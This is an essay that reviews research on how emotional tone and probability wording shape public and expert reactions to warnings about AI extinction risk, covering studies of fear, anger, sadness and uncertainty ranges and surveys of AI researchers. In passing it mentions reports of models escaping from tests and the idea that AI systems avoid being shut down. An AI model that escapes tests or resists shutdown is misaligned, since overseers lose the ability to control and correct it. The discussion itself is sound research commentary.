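Credibility made more difference than efficacy here, and the only negative result came when a less credible source offered little hope of a remedy. Sacks might describe a warning from Anthropic in roughly those terms. The finding also makes the lower credibility of Roniger's frightening article look more serious.

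### Judging a risk by how it feels

Paul Slovic and his colleagues proposed that people often judge a risk by how good or bad the thing makes them feel, without working out how likely the harm is. They call this the affect heuristic. In an experiment that Melissa Finucane, Slovic and two colleagues published in 2000, people who had read that nuclear power had large benefits then judged its risks to be lower, although the text contained no information about risks. This seems to have happened because reading about the benefits made them feel better about nuclear power. Someone who enjoys using chatbots may likewise dismiss the risk of extinction, and someone whose employer has just replaced her with a chatbot may readily believe in it, though neither experience is much evidence about whether people can control superintelligence.

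The feeling can also spread from one risk to others. In 1983, Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky found that people who had just read a newspaper account of a tragic death gave higher estimates of how often many kinds of misfortune happen. The increase was no larger for risks that resembled the death in the story. In Hoes and Gilardi's first study, extinction headlines may have raised ratings of AI's present harms in the same way, by making people feel worse about AI in general.

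Strong feelings can also make people less sensitive to probability. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001) asked people what they would pay to avoid different chances of an unpleasant outcome. The median price was $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. For the same chances of a painful but harmless electric shock, the median prices were $7 and $10. Participants cared much more about whether a shock was possible than about how likely it was. If people think about extinction in the same way, warnings of a 1% chance and a 50% chance might produce fairly similar reactions.

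### Fear and anger

Negative emotions differ in how they affect people's estimates of risk. Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner (2001), in *Fear, Anger, and Risk*, found that fearful people made pessimistic estimates, while angry people were about as optimistic as happy ones. They argued that fear comes with a sense that events are uncertain and outside one's control, whereas angry people tend to feel sure of what happened and able to do something about it.

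Lerner and three colleagues repeated the test on 973 Americans about two months after the attacks of September 11, 2001. They used news material and a writing task to make some participants more afraid of terrorism and others angrier about it. Those made more afraid gave higher estimates of risk and planned more precautions. *The influence of fear on risk taking* (Wake, Wormwood and Satpute, 2020), a later meta-analysis of 68 samples, found the same tendency for fear. The average correlation was 0.22, which is small to moderate, and the studies varied a lot.

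In the terrorism study, anger probably made people more accurate. On average, participants thought they had about a 20% chance of being hurt in a terrorist attack within a year. If that had been right for everyone, nearly 60 million Americans would have been hurt. Anger lowered estimates that were far too high, but if people had been underestimating the danger, it would have made them less accurate. People can't tell from their fear or anger whether they are overestimating or underestimating a risk.

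*Emotions and Policy Views* (Algan, Davoine, Stantcheva and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent study of fear and anger. In one experiment, some Americans watched a video meant to frighten them, which showed desperate people trapped by Californian wildfires. Others watched a version meant to make them angry, which also blamed the fire on an electricity company that had failed to replace old equipment and on a government that favoured corporations.

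The angry version increased support for climate policies by about 12% of the gap between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump voters in 2024. It also moved general attitudes to climate change by 22% of that gap and willingness to do things like flying less by 24%. The frightening version had no statistically significant effect on any of these. The paper is an unfinished draft and gives two sample sizes, 6,366 and 5,390, but either is large for an experiment of this kind.

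Algan and colleagues conclude that anger, but not fear, changes people's views on climate policy. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because viewers of the angry version of the video also learned that a company's negligence had started the fire and that nobody had properly held it to account. Those facts give even a calm viewer a reason to want stricter rules. To isolate the effect of anger, the researchers would have needed to give both groups the same facts about the company.

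Their other experiment tested whether an emotion could affect opinions on unrelated policies. One group watched videos about wildfires and corruption, then answered questions about trade, immigration and taxes. Compared with a neutral group, they became more opposed to free trade, by about 15% of the gap between the two candidates' voters, and more supportive of restricting immigration and redistributing wealth. Turning against trade because of anger left over from the videos would be bad reasoning, since wildfires are no evidence about tariffs. But the change may not have come from that anger, because the researchers had also asked the group what made them "really angry and revolted" about trade with countries such as China, which may have led people to think of reasons against trade.

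Coxon's thread resembles the angry video more than the frightening one, because he accused named companies of gambling with other people's lives. If these results carry over, his accusation may have done more for regulation than his colleagues' fear did. But Lerner's work suggests that readers angered by the thread might want the companies punished yet think catastrophe less likely than frightened readers do.

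### Anxiety and the search for information

The political scientists George Marcus, W. Russell Neuman and Michael MacKuen take a more favorable view of fear in *Affective Intelligence and Political Judgment* (2000). They argue that citizens normally rely on habits such as party loyalty, but when something unfamiliar makes them anxious, they stop, look for information and reconsider. On this theory, a frightening warning about AI could improve debate even if it contained no new facts, because it would prompt people to look for some.

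Ted Brader tested part of this theory in *Striking a Responsive Chord* (2005). During a Democratic primary for governor of Massachusetts, he showed 286 people campaign advertisements within a news programme. In one comparison, everyone heard the same negative script, but for some people it was accompanied by ominous music and grim pictures. The frightening version made viewers rely less on their existing preferences and more on what they had just learned about the candidates. It also persuaded more of them. Because the words stayed the same, this is a better test of tone than most experiments on warnings.

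Other evidence for the theory comes from election surveys, in which anxious voters seem to rely less on party loyalty. Jonathan Ladd and Gabriel Lenz argued in 2008 that these surveys can mislead, because people who already dislike a candidate tend to become anxious about him. Their anxiety would then result from their opinion rather than lead them to reconsider it. Brader's experiment avoids this problem because he randomly chose who saw the frightening advertisement.

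When anxious people look for information, they may favor threatening information. Shana Gadarian and Bethany Albertson (2014), in *Anxiety, Immigration, and the Search for Information*, asked some participants to write down what worried them about immigration and then let everyone browse a website of news stories. The anxious participants read more of the threatening stories than of the others, remembered them better and agreed with them more. In their book *Anxious Politics* (2015), Albertson and Gadarian also found that anxious people were more trusting of those who seemed able to protect them and more supportive of protective policies.

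Marcus and his colleagues may be right that anxiety sends people looking for news about AI but wrong that it leaves them better informed. Threatening stories are often the relevant ones. Someone who suspects a gas leak, for example, should read about gas leaks. But a reader who finds ten accounts of models escaping from tests, and no accounts of tests in which nothing happened, will probably overestimate how often models escape. Algan and colleagues cite research that links anxiety with seeking political information and anger with distrust of new information, so an angry reader might not look for news at all.

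A sharper test of reasoning is whether frightened people can still tell strong arguments from weak ones. Tannenbaum and colleagues collected several small experiments that varied the strength of the arguments, with mixed results. In an experiment on environmental risks, Meijnders and two colleagues found that frightening people raised their response to strong arguments by 0.47 standard deviations and lowered their response to weak ones by 0.27, as expected if fear makes people think harder. In another experiment, the same team found that fear increased persuasion by almost the same amount whether the arguments were strong or weak. Das and two colleagues found cases in which people who had been told they were especially vulnerable moved toward weak arguments and away from strong ones. None of these comparisons had more than 54 people, so they don't establish whether fear generally helps or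 harms this ability.

### Sadness and grief

The evidence that sadness makes people think more carefully is somewhat better, but it has an important gap. In *Mood and Persuasion* (1990), Herbert Bless and three colleagues put students in a happy or sad mood, then gave them strong or weak arguments for raising student fees. Strong arguments persuaded the sad students much more than weak ones did, while the happy students responded about equally to both. The sad students reasoned better, but the comparison doesn't show whether sadness made them more careful or happiness made the others careless.

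Sadness also affects whom people blame. Keltner and two colleagues found in 1993 that sad people tended to attribute events to circumstances, while angry people tended to attribute them to someone's actions. In a 2008 experiment by Deborah Small and Lerner, sad participants recommended more public assistance for a welfare recipient than angry ones did. A sad reader of Coxon's thread might therefore pay more attention to the competition that keeps each company building, while an angry reader might pay more attention to the executives. Both can be part of a correct explanation, but they suggest different remedies, because replacing an executive does little to stop a race that the next executive would continue.

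Sad people aren't more careful about everything. David DeSteno and colleagues found in 2000 that sad people overestimated how often sad things happen, much as angry people overestimated how often infuriating things happen. Sadness can also make people impatient. In *The Financial Costs of Sadness* (2013), Lerner, Ye Li and Elke Weber offered people a choice between money now and more money in three months. To be paid immediately, the typical sad participant would accept 13% to 34% less than the typical participant in a neutral mood. This counts against the idea that sadness will make the public care more about the next decade.

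The sadness in these experiments usually comes from a film or a memory and fades within the hour, whereas grief lasts longer. The best-developed research on grief for an expected loss concerns climate change. *Ecological grief as a mental health response to climate change-related loss* (Ashlee Cunsolo and Neville Ellis, 2018) describes grief over places and ways of life that people had lost or expected to lose. Caroline Hickman and colleagues (2021) surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. Of these, 56% agreed that "humanity is doomed" and 45% said their feelings about climate change harmed their daily lives.

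Whether such pessimism leads to action seems to depend on what people are pessimistic about. *How Hope and Doubt Affect Climate Change Mobilization* (Marlon et al., 2019) found that Americans who doubted whether humans could do anything about climate change were less supportive of climate policy and less willing to act politically. Those who doubted that enough people would make the effort were more supportive. The survey can't show whether the doubt came before the opposition, since people who oppose a policy may tell themselves that nothing would help. Still, it suggests that "we are not doing enough" and "nothing will work" could have opposite effects, even when both speakers think disaster is likely. Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" post doesn't fit neatly with either message, because he declared that humanity would fail but gave his readers a reason to keep trying.

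*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024) reports a much larger experiment, in which Madalina Vlasceanu and many colleagues compared 11 ways of encouraging people to respond to climate change among 59,440 participants in 63 countries. The message designed to arouse negative emotions increased sharing of climate information the most, by about 12%. But neither it nor any of the other ten increased the time people spent on a tedious task that paid for trees to be planted, and several reduced it.

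Neither Roniger nor Hoes and Gilardi tested a message of grief about AI. Climate research is only a rough substitute because people have watched glaciers shrink and forests burn, so they can grieve for losses that have already happened. Grief over extinction by AI is based entirely on a forecast, and it would be misplaced if the forecast were wrong.

### An emotion the speaker shows

In one experiment in *The Persuasive Power of Emotions* (2015), by Gerben van Kleef and two colleagues, participants learned of a plan to drop bobsleighing from the Olympics and saw someone react with either sadness or happiness. Those who saw the sad reaction came to view bobsleighing more favorably. They seem to have treated the sadness as a sign that the sport was worth keeping. The effect was weaker when the researchers gave participants something else to think about, which suggests that participants were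 drawing a conclusion from the emotion and not just coming to feel it themselves.

Clark's audience could likewise infer that he wouldn't be afraid unless he had seen something alarming. But most people know little about bobsleighing and have no reason to suspect a stranger of faking sadness over it, while a listener who believes Sacks's charge against Anthropic may take Clark's fear as a sign of manipulation. That would produce reactance, which is resistance to a message because it feels like pressure. An experiment could test this by having the same speaker present the same facts calmly and fearfully, and telling only some listeners about his financial interests.

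Algan and colleagues used a language model to help classify the emotion in about a million social media posts on climate change. Angry posts got about 50% more reposts than posts by the same user that expressed no emotion, and fearful posts got about 19% more. Sad posts had no clear advantage. Users may express anger mainly when something newsworthy has happened, which would increase reposts anyway, though the researchers adjusted for the month of each post. If warnings about AI spread in a similar way, the public will see more angry warnings than sad ones, regardless of which are better argued.

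## How readers respond to numbers and stated uncertainty

Psychologists have tested how people read phrases like Coxon's "strong chance", often using reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science. IPCC authors choose from a short list of phrases, and a table in each report defines every phrase as a range of probabilities.

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 people at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and estimate the probability each sentence was meant to convey. Some participants saw only the sentences, some could also open the IPCC's table defining its probability phrases, and others saw the numerical range next to the phrase in each sentence. The table below compares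 the IPCC's definitions with participants' median estimates.

| Phrase | IPCC definition | Median reading, no range in the sentence | Median reading, range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Estimates varied widely around the medians. A quarter of participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Putting the range in the sentence reduced the share of estimates outside the IPCC's definitions, but only from 53% to 41%.

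Without a range, the typical reader did not distinguish between "unlikely" and "very unlikely". The wording may be partly responsible, because the researchers had rewritten some sentences as double negatives, such as a claim that heat waves were very unlikely not to become more frequent. But Budescu (2016) reports in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* that people also misread the other phrases in a much larger survey, with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. The public in all 25 samples read the phrases as closer to 50% than the authors intended. Printing the ranges helped everywhere and made people's interpretations more similar across languages.

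If people read probability words about AI in the same way, warnings that use those words instead of numbers make experts seem to agree more than they do. A sceptic who calls extinction "very unlikely" may mean one chance in a million, but many readers will think of something like one in five. Someone who calls it "very likely" and means 98% will also sound less sure than they are.

Where the number appears also affects how readers interpret a probability phrase. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, ran a similar experiment on 924 people with sentences from US intelligence reports. They measured how far each reader's range overlapped with the official one. If the official range is 5–20% and a reader gives 1–15%, the two share 10 points of a 19-point span, an overlap of 53%. The average overlap was 66% when the range stood in brackets beside the phrase and 32% when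 readers saw no range. Providing the range through a link, or in a box that appeared when readers pointed at the phrase, helped much less. In one of Budescu's surveys, people opened the linked table only about one time in eight.

Giving a probability doesn't make a warning clear if the event is described vaguely. Budescu and colleagues point out that two people who agree on what "very unlikely" means may still disagree about a "large abrupt transition" in ocean currents because they have different ideas of "large". Similarly, two readers told of a 10% chance of "catastrophe" may both remember the 10%, even though one thinks of a stock market crash and the other of extinction.

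### One risk in three forms

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years. She can express this as a percentage, a frequency or a yearly rate.

| Form | Wording |
|---|---|
| Percentage | There is a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction within ten years. |
| Frequency | Out of 100 futures that look equally plausible today, AI causes human extinction within ten years in 10. |
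| Yearly rate | In each of the next ten years, there is about a 1% chance that AI will cause human extinction. |

If r is the yearly risk, humanity survives ten years with probability (1 − r)^10. Setting this equal to 0.9 gives r = 1.05%.

Readers can misunderstand a percentage if they aren't told what it is a percentage of. In 2005, Gerd Gigerenzer and four colleagues asked people in five cities what a 30% chance of rain tomorrow meant. Many thought it would rain for 30% of the day or over 30% of the area. New York was the only city where most people chose the meteorologists' meaning, that it rains on 30% of days like tomorrow. Someone could similarly take a 10% chance of extinction to mean that AI will kill a tenth of humanity.

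Frequencies make clear which group a risk estimate refers to, but they can also make the risk more vivid. In a study that Paul Slovic and two colleagues published in 2000, psychologists and psychiatrists decided whether to discharge a patient from hospital. 21% refused when they read that similar patients had a 20% chance of committing violence, and 41% refused when they read that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would do so. The second wording probably made them picture the violent patients. Extinction is harder to picture than a patient, so the effect might be weaker there.

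A risk sounds smaller when it is stated over a shorter period. In 1978, Slovic and two colleagues told some people that the chance of dying on a single car trip was about one in 3.5 million, and told others that the chance over 50 years of driving was about one in 100. Of those given the 50-year figure, 39% said they would wear seat belts more, compared with 10% of those given the single-trip figure. A speaker can therefore describe about the same AI risk as "1% a year" to reassure people or "10% in a decade" to alarm them.

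A yearly rate isn't quite equivalent to a 10% chance over ten years, because a single rate implies constant risk. Hubinger considers the risk from present models low, so on his view most of the danger must come later in the ten years. The conversion still shows how much the newspapers changed his claim when they gave the date as 2030. A 10% chance between September 2026 and the end of 2030 is about 2.4% a year, more than twice the rate implied by 10% in ten years.

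How a question is asked can also change the estimates people give. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament that Narayanan and Kapoor criticised, asked members of the public how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. People who answered in percentages gave a median of 2%. Another group, who first saw the odds of some rare events and then answered in the form "one in X", gave a median of about one in 30 million. The second group had both the examples and a different answer format, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more. Many people seem to have no settled estimate, and the median p(doom) of 11% in AI Impacts' poll may partly reflect how the question was asked.

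### Trust in the number and in its source

Speakers often leave out uncertainty because they fear it will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this fear in four online experiments and one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in all.

In the first experiment, some participants read that an official report put the number of unemployed people in the UK at 1,484,000. Others also saw a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000". A third group saw no range but read that "there is some uncertainty around this estimate, it could be somewhat higher or lower". Other participants read similar texts about tigers in India or global warming. Across the three topics, average trust in the number was 4.52 with no stated uncertainty, 4.31 with a range and 3.51 with the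 vague sentence. Average trust in the report's writers was 4.55, 4.58 and 4.19, respectively.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the test on 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Everyone read that about 17% of infected people aged 70 to 80 needed hospital care. One group also saw "(range between 10% and 34%)", and another saw a vague sentence like the one about unemployment. The next table gives the effect of each statement, in standard deviations, compared with giving the number alone.

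| | Trust in the number: range | Trust in the number: vague sentence | Trust in the source: range | Trust in the source: vague sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Bles and colleagues, four online experiments | −0.15 | −0.55 | −0.03 | −0.21 |
| Kerr and colleagues, 12 countries | −0.11 | −0.19 | −0.04 | −0.09 |

The effects of a range on trust in the source are too small to distinguish from zero. The largest effect in the table, 0.55, means that if we picked one person at random from those who read the vague sentence and one from those who saw the number alone, the first would trust the number less about 65% of the time. For the effect of 0.15, the figure would be about 54%.

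As van der Bles and colleagues point out, it is reasonable for readers to trust a number somewhat less when they learn it could be far off. Losing trust in people because they admitted uncertainty would be a real drawback of honesty, but giving a range seems to avoid this.

The BBC experiment gave 1,531 readers a live news story about the unemployment rate. When the story gave the rate as "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)", readers thought the figure less certain than when it gave only 3.9%, but they trusted the figure, the statisticians and the journalist about as much. The word "estimated" alone had no significant effect on how uncertain the figure seemed. In another experiment, about migration from the EU, people who disliked immigration trusted the figures less in general but reacted to the stated uncertainty in much the same way as everyone else.

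When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range given for unemployment, readers' sense of how uncertain the figure was hardly changed. That may be because few people know whether 142,000 is a wide range for a count of the unemployed. Budescu's participants, however, gave narrower ranges themselves when they were shown narrower ones. Probabilities run only from 0% to 100%, so readers can more easily see that Carlsmith's range of 1% to 40% is very wide.

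### From measured facts to personal credences

Officials can count unemployed people, tigers and hospital cases, and the ranges for these figures come from statistical methods with a track record. An extinction estimate is how likely a researcher thinks an unprecedented event is. AI Impacts noted in its *Paper Summary* of the 2020 experiments that the experiments had not covered the probabilities people attach to beliefs.

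Forecasts are a little closer to the AI case. In their second study, Kerr and colleagues told British participants that COVID-19 would kill about 591 people a day in the coming week. Adding a range of 371 to 1,081 didn't significantly reduce trust in the figure or its source. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, included predictions for 2025 and 2050. One was that the number of tigers in India could fall to 2,226 by 2025, with a range of 1,945 to 2,491. Again, adding a range had no significant effect on trust. But Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner found in 2020 that people trusted scientists less when a forecast of COVID-19 deaths was given as a fairly wide range instead of a single number. Their result may be more relevant to AI, because ranges for extinction by AI are usually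 far wider than those for tigers.

Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons tested something closer to a credence in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018). In 11 studies with 4,806 people, participants received advice about uncertain events, such as the results of sports matches. They thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of advisers who gave a numerical probability or a range. This suggests that Hubinger may have lost less trust by saying "more than 10%" than Wolfe did by admitting that he didn't know what probability to give. But people have no comparable experience for judging a forecast of extinction, whereas sports forecasters can build up a record within a season and people know roughly how often favourites lose.

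Open disagreement between experts seems to do more harm than stating a range or probability. In 2020, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice reviewed experiments on scientific uncertainty and found that error ranges and probabilities had positive effects or none, while disagreement among scientists tended to have negative effects. A researcher who gives her own range of 5% to 15% would therefore probably lose little trust. An article reporting that experts' estimates run from "literally zero" to 98% might lower trust in all of them, though leaving out the disagreement would mislead readers.

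A single range can also hide whether experts are unsure or disagree. "Experts put the risk between 1% and 40%" could mean that every expert is very unsure, or that half are confident it is 1% and half that it is 40%. Readers may choose the interpretation that suits them. Nathan Dieckmann and colleagues showed in *Seeing What You Want to See* (2017) that people's beliefs and values influenced where in a range they thought the true number probably lay. The effect was smaller when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear, so a speaker who gives a range should probably add her best estimate.

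Ranges may also help a speaker keep readers' trust when she later revises her estimate. In an experiment by Eleonore Batteux and colleagues, which Kerr and colleagues describe, people saw either a single figure or a range for how well a COVID-19 vaccine worked, and then saw conflicting evidence. Those who had seen the single figure ended up trusting the communicator less. AI researchers revise their estimates often. Carlsmith's estimate rose from about 5% to more than 10% but stayed well inside the range he had published, which might have made the change easier for readers to accept.

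### Whether skill with numbers makes people more partisan

The best-known evidence that numbers can deepen disagreement comes from *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2013), in which Kahan, Peters and colleagues gave Americans a table of invented results and asked what it showed. In a version of the task given in *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75, while in cities without gun control it rose in 107 and fell in 21. The table favours gun control, because crime rose in 75% of the cities with it and 84% of the others. Someone who compares only 223 with 107 will conclude that gun control increases crime.

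Kahan and colleagues asked people to interpret a table of numbers. When the table was about a skin cream, people who scored well on a maths test were more likely to read it correctly. When it was about gun control, their skill helped mainly if the correct answer suited their politics, so the most numerate liberals and conservatives disagreed most. The researchers concluded that people use mathematical skill selectively to defend their side's beliefs. If that is generally true, numbers in a warning about AI might widen disagreement among the readers best able to understand them.

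Most later attempts have not reproduced this result. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, count one successful replication by an independent team, six failures and three mixed results. Kahan and Peters had replied that small, unrepresentative samples might explain the failures, so Stagnaro and colleagues used a representative sample of 2,355 Americans and five political topics. Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics, but more numerate participants read it correctly more often whether or not the answer suited them.

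Two other studies fit this reasonably well. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, a study of 1,114 people, Democrats and Republicans were about equally accurate on every question. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* found that numerate people were better at telling two invented studies apart, but it was inconclusive on whether numeracy changed how much people favoured the study they agreed with.

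The evidence therefore gives little reason to fear that numbers make skilled readers more partisan, but partisanship can still distort how people read them. Participants in these tasks can also calculate the correct answer, whereas readers can't check Hubinger's 10% that way. His number can reduce disagreement about what he believes, but two people who understand it may still disagree about whether he is right.

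### Anchoring on a stated figure

Even a number that readers reject may influence them. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of the UN's members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65. Psychologists call this anchoring. It replicated very well when a Many Labs project tested it in 36 samples, unlike the terror management result that the later Many Labs 4 could not reproduce.

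Printed numbers don't always anchor readers. After their main experiment, Wintle and colleagues asked participants what phrases such as "very likely" meant to them personally. Those who had seen the official ranges gave much the same answers as those who hadn't. But most people already have some sense of what "very likely" means, and few have a firm estimate of the chance of extinction by AI. The large gap between the Forecasting Research Institute's two groups suggests that people's estimates of that chance would be easy to move.

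It's hard to tell anchoring from learning. If someone who thought the risk was 1% reads Hubinger's post and moves to 5%, she may have sensibly given weight to an expert's view, or the number 10 may have stuck in her mind. Researchers could separate the two by showing some people a 10% estimate from a named researcher and showing others the same figure from what is clearly a random number generator. Any shift in the second group would be anchoring, and only the extra shift in the first group could be learning.

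### Small differences in a dreadful risk

Numbers are useful only if readers react differently to different numbers. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Probability Neglect* (2002) that when an outcome arouses strong emotion, people focus on how bad it is and think too little about how likely it is. He asked law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from their drinking water. Raising the risk from one in a million to one in 100,000 nearly tripled the average payment when he described the cancer plainly, but less than doubled it when he described the cancer in gruesome detail.

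Rottenstreich and Hsee also thought emotion explained why their participants responded weakly to the probability of an electric shock. Peter McGraw, Eldar Shafir and Alexander Todorov offered another explanation in 2010. People can easily multiply a $20 loss by 99%, but a shock has no obvious dollar value to multiply, so they tend to judge how unpleasant it would be and largely ignore the probability. Extinction has no obvious price either, so if McGraw and colleagues are right, describing it more calmly would do little to make readers respond differently to a 1% risk than to a 10% risk.

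Ignoring that difference is sometimes harmless. If a safety rule is justified at any risk above one in a thousand, both figures justify it, so a reader who reacts to them in the same way will support the right policy. Ignoring the difference does harm when the threshold lies between the figures, as it might for a long ban on more capable models that is justified at 10% but not at 1%. It also does harm if readers can't tell 10% from one in a million, because that leaves them open to Pascal's mugging.

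## How experts and officials respond to warnings and probabilities

Most participants in these experiments were students or members of the public. It is only partly true that AI researchers and officials care less about tone and make better use of numbers, even though researchers can check a warning against what they already know and officials who read risk assessments for a living have practice with probabilities.

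### The wording of the extinction question

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In 2023 it asked each respondent for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", randomly varying the cause and the period in the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers.

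| Cause and period in the question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 19.4% |

The first and third medians are inconsistent. Losing control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction (terrorists might also use AI to design a virus), so extinction through loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. No researcher contradicted herself, because each answered only one version. But naming a particular route to disaster seems to have raised the estimates, probably by making the disaster easier to imagine. Eric Johnson and three colleagues found something similar in 1993, when people offered to pay more for flight insurance that covered only terrorism than for insurance that covered death from any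 cause.

In a post that DailyAI reproduced, AI Impacts called the answers to its various questions consistent, which they are in the sense that no median is near 0.1% or 50%. But a legislator who would support a strict law only if the risk were above 7% would support it under one of the two wordings and not the other. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported a more basic objection, that asking about extinction promotes the idea that AI might cause it.

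AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The median answer to the first question was 10%, twice the 2023 figure, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The mean rose much less, from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to give round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few change their answers. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%. If two in every hundred researchers had answered 5% instead, the overall median would have been below 10%.

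AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers who had published at leading venues to take its survey, and analysed answers from 1,580. It thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies publish less than they used to. The survey is therefore weak evidence of whether Hubinger's colleagues agree with him. It also took place a year and a half before the Hugging Face break-in.

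The wording of a question affects the dates researchers give even more than the probabilities they give. The typical respondent saw a 50% chance that by 2042 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and AI Impacts says it isn't clear why they are 56 years apart.

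Survey results can lose important details when people repeat them. Aaron Scher of MIRI told TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that the median researcher sees "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all", but the survey question also covered permanent disempowerment, which people might survive. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts how much harm AI might do over five years. According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, they gave a 10% chance of catastrophe if safeguards don't improve. Catastrophe was defined as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so someone could accept that estimate and still think extinction almost impossible. The financial threshold is a tenth of the damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise.

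Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers, in an open-ended question, what worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, according to Portfolio. This is consistent with AI Impacts' findings, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about disinformation, which she may consider certain.

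Some experts won't give a number. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparable loss of control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors put the risk at 60–80% and others called it low. A third group said too little is known to estimate it. A median of the numerical answers would leave out that third group.

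### Familiarity with safety arguments

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. He asked how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety and how far they agreed with statements such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". One of the ideas was instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals would have similar reasons to gain resources and avoid being shut down. 63% of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name.

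The better people knew the idea, the less they thought the risks were overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in their answers. A second idea, scalable oversight, concerns ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Among those who knew it fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

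Field suggests that sceptics may be unfamiliar with the arguments rather than unconvinced by them, but the correlation between familiarity and concern could also arise because people who already fear AI have more reason to read about AI safety. About 9% of his respondents worked in AI safety, most of them recruited through a fellowship he belonged to, and they could account for much of the correlation. Knowing a subject's vocabulary also doesn't show that someone is right about it, since people who can explain what a rising sign is, for example, are probably more likely to believe in astrology.

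Field also randomly gave each participant one of four short readings, including a vivid, emotional scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and a WIRED article about AI misuse that didn't mention extinction. Aschenbrenner's scenario changed people's views no more than the WIRED article did. This is consistent with experts ignoring tone, but only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 per reading, so Field could easily have missed a moderate effect. One participant complained that a reading offered "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

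Specialists who criticised the warnings of September 2026 also asked for more detail. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, explained why an AI's design for a deadly virus would probably fail in the laboratory, where one step out of order can ruin the result. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. A calmer post from Hubinger or a more precise percentage would not have answered either objection.

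### The persuasion tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who have outstanding records of predicting world events but mostly don't specialise in AI. Over a period of months, participants made forecasts alone, discussed them with their own group, worked in mixed teams, and then read what another team had written. The institute paid participants for accurate short-term forecasts and persuasive explanations. For questions about the distant future, it instead paid those who correctly predicted what other people would say.

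After four months of discussion, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were 12% and about 2%. The organisers concluded that neither group had materially changed the other's mind.

The organisers found this puzzling, because two people who respect each other's judgement and share their evidence should normally end up closer together. They suggested that participants looked for arguments that supported their existing views, which is easy to do when forecasts can't be checked for decades. In support, they found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. These people also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

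Exchanging percentages also could not settle whether each group was right to discount the other. The forecasters had a fair reason to discount the AI experts, since people who fear AI are more likely to study its dangers. The experts could fairly doubt the forecasters, whose good record on elections and wars may not carry over to superintelligence.

In 2023 the institute tried again with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't, choosing them because they disagreed strongly. The participants spent eight weeks on one question, the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity wouldn't recover.

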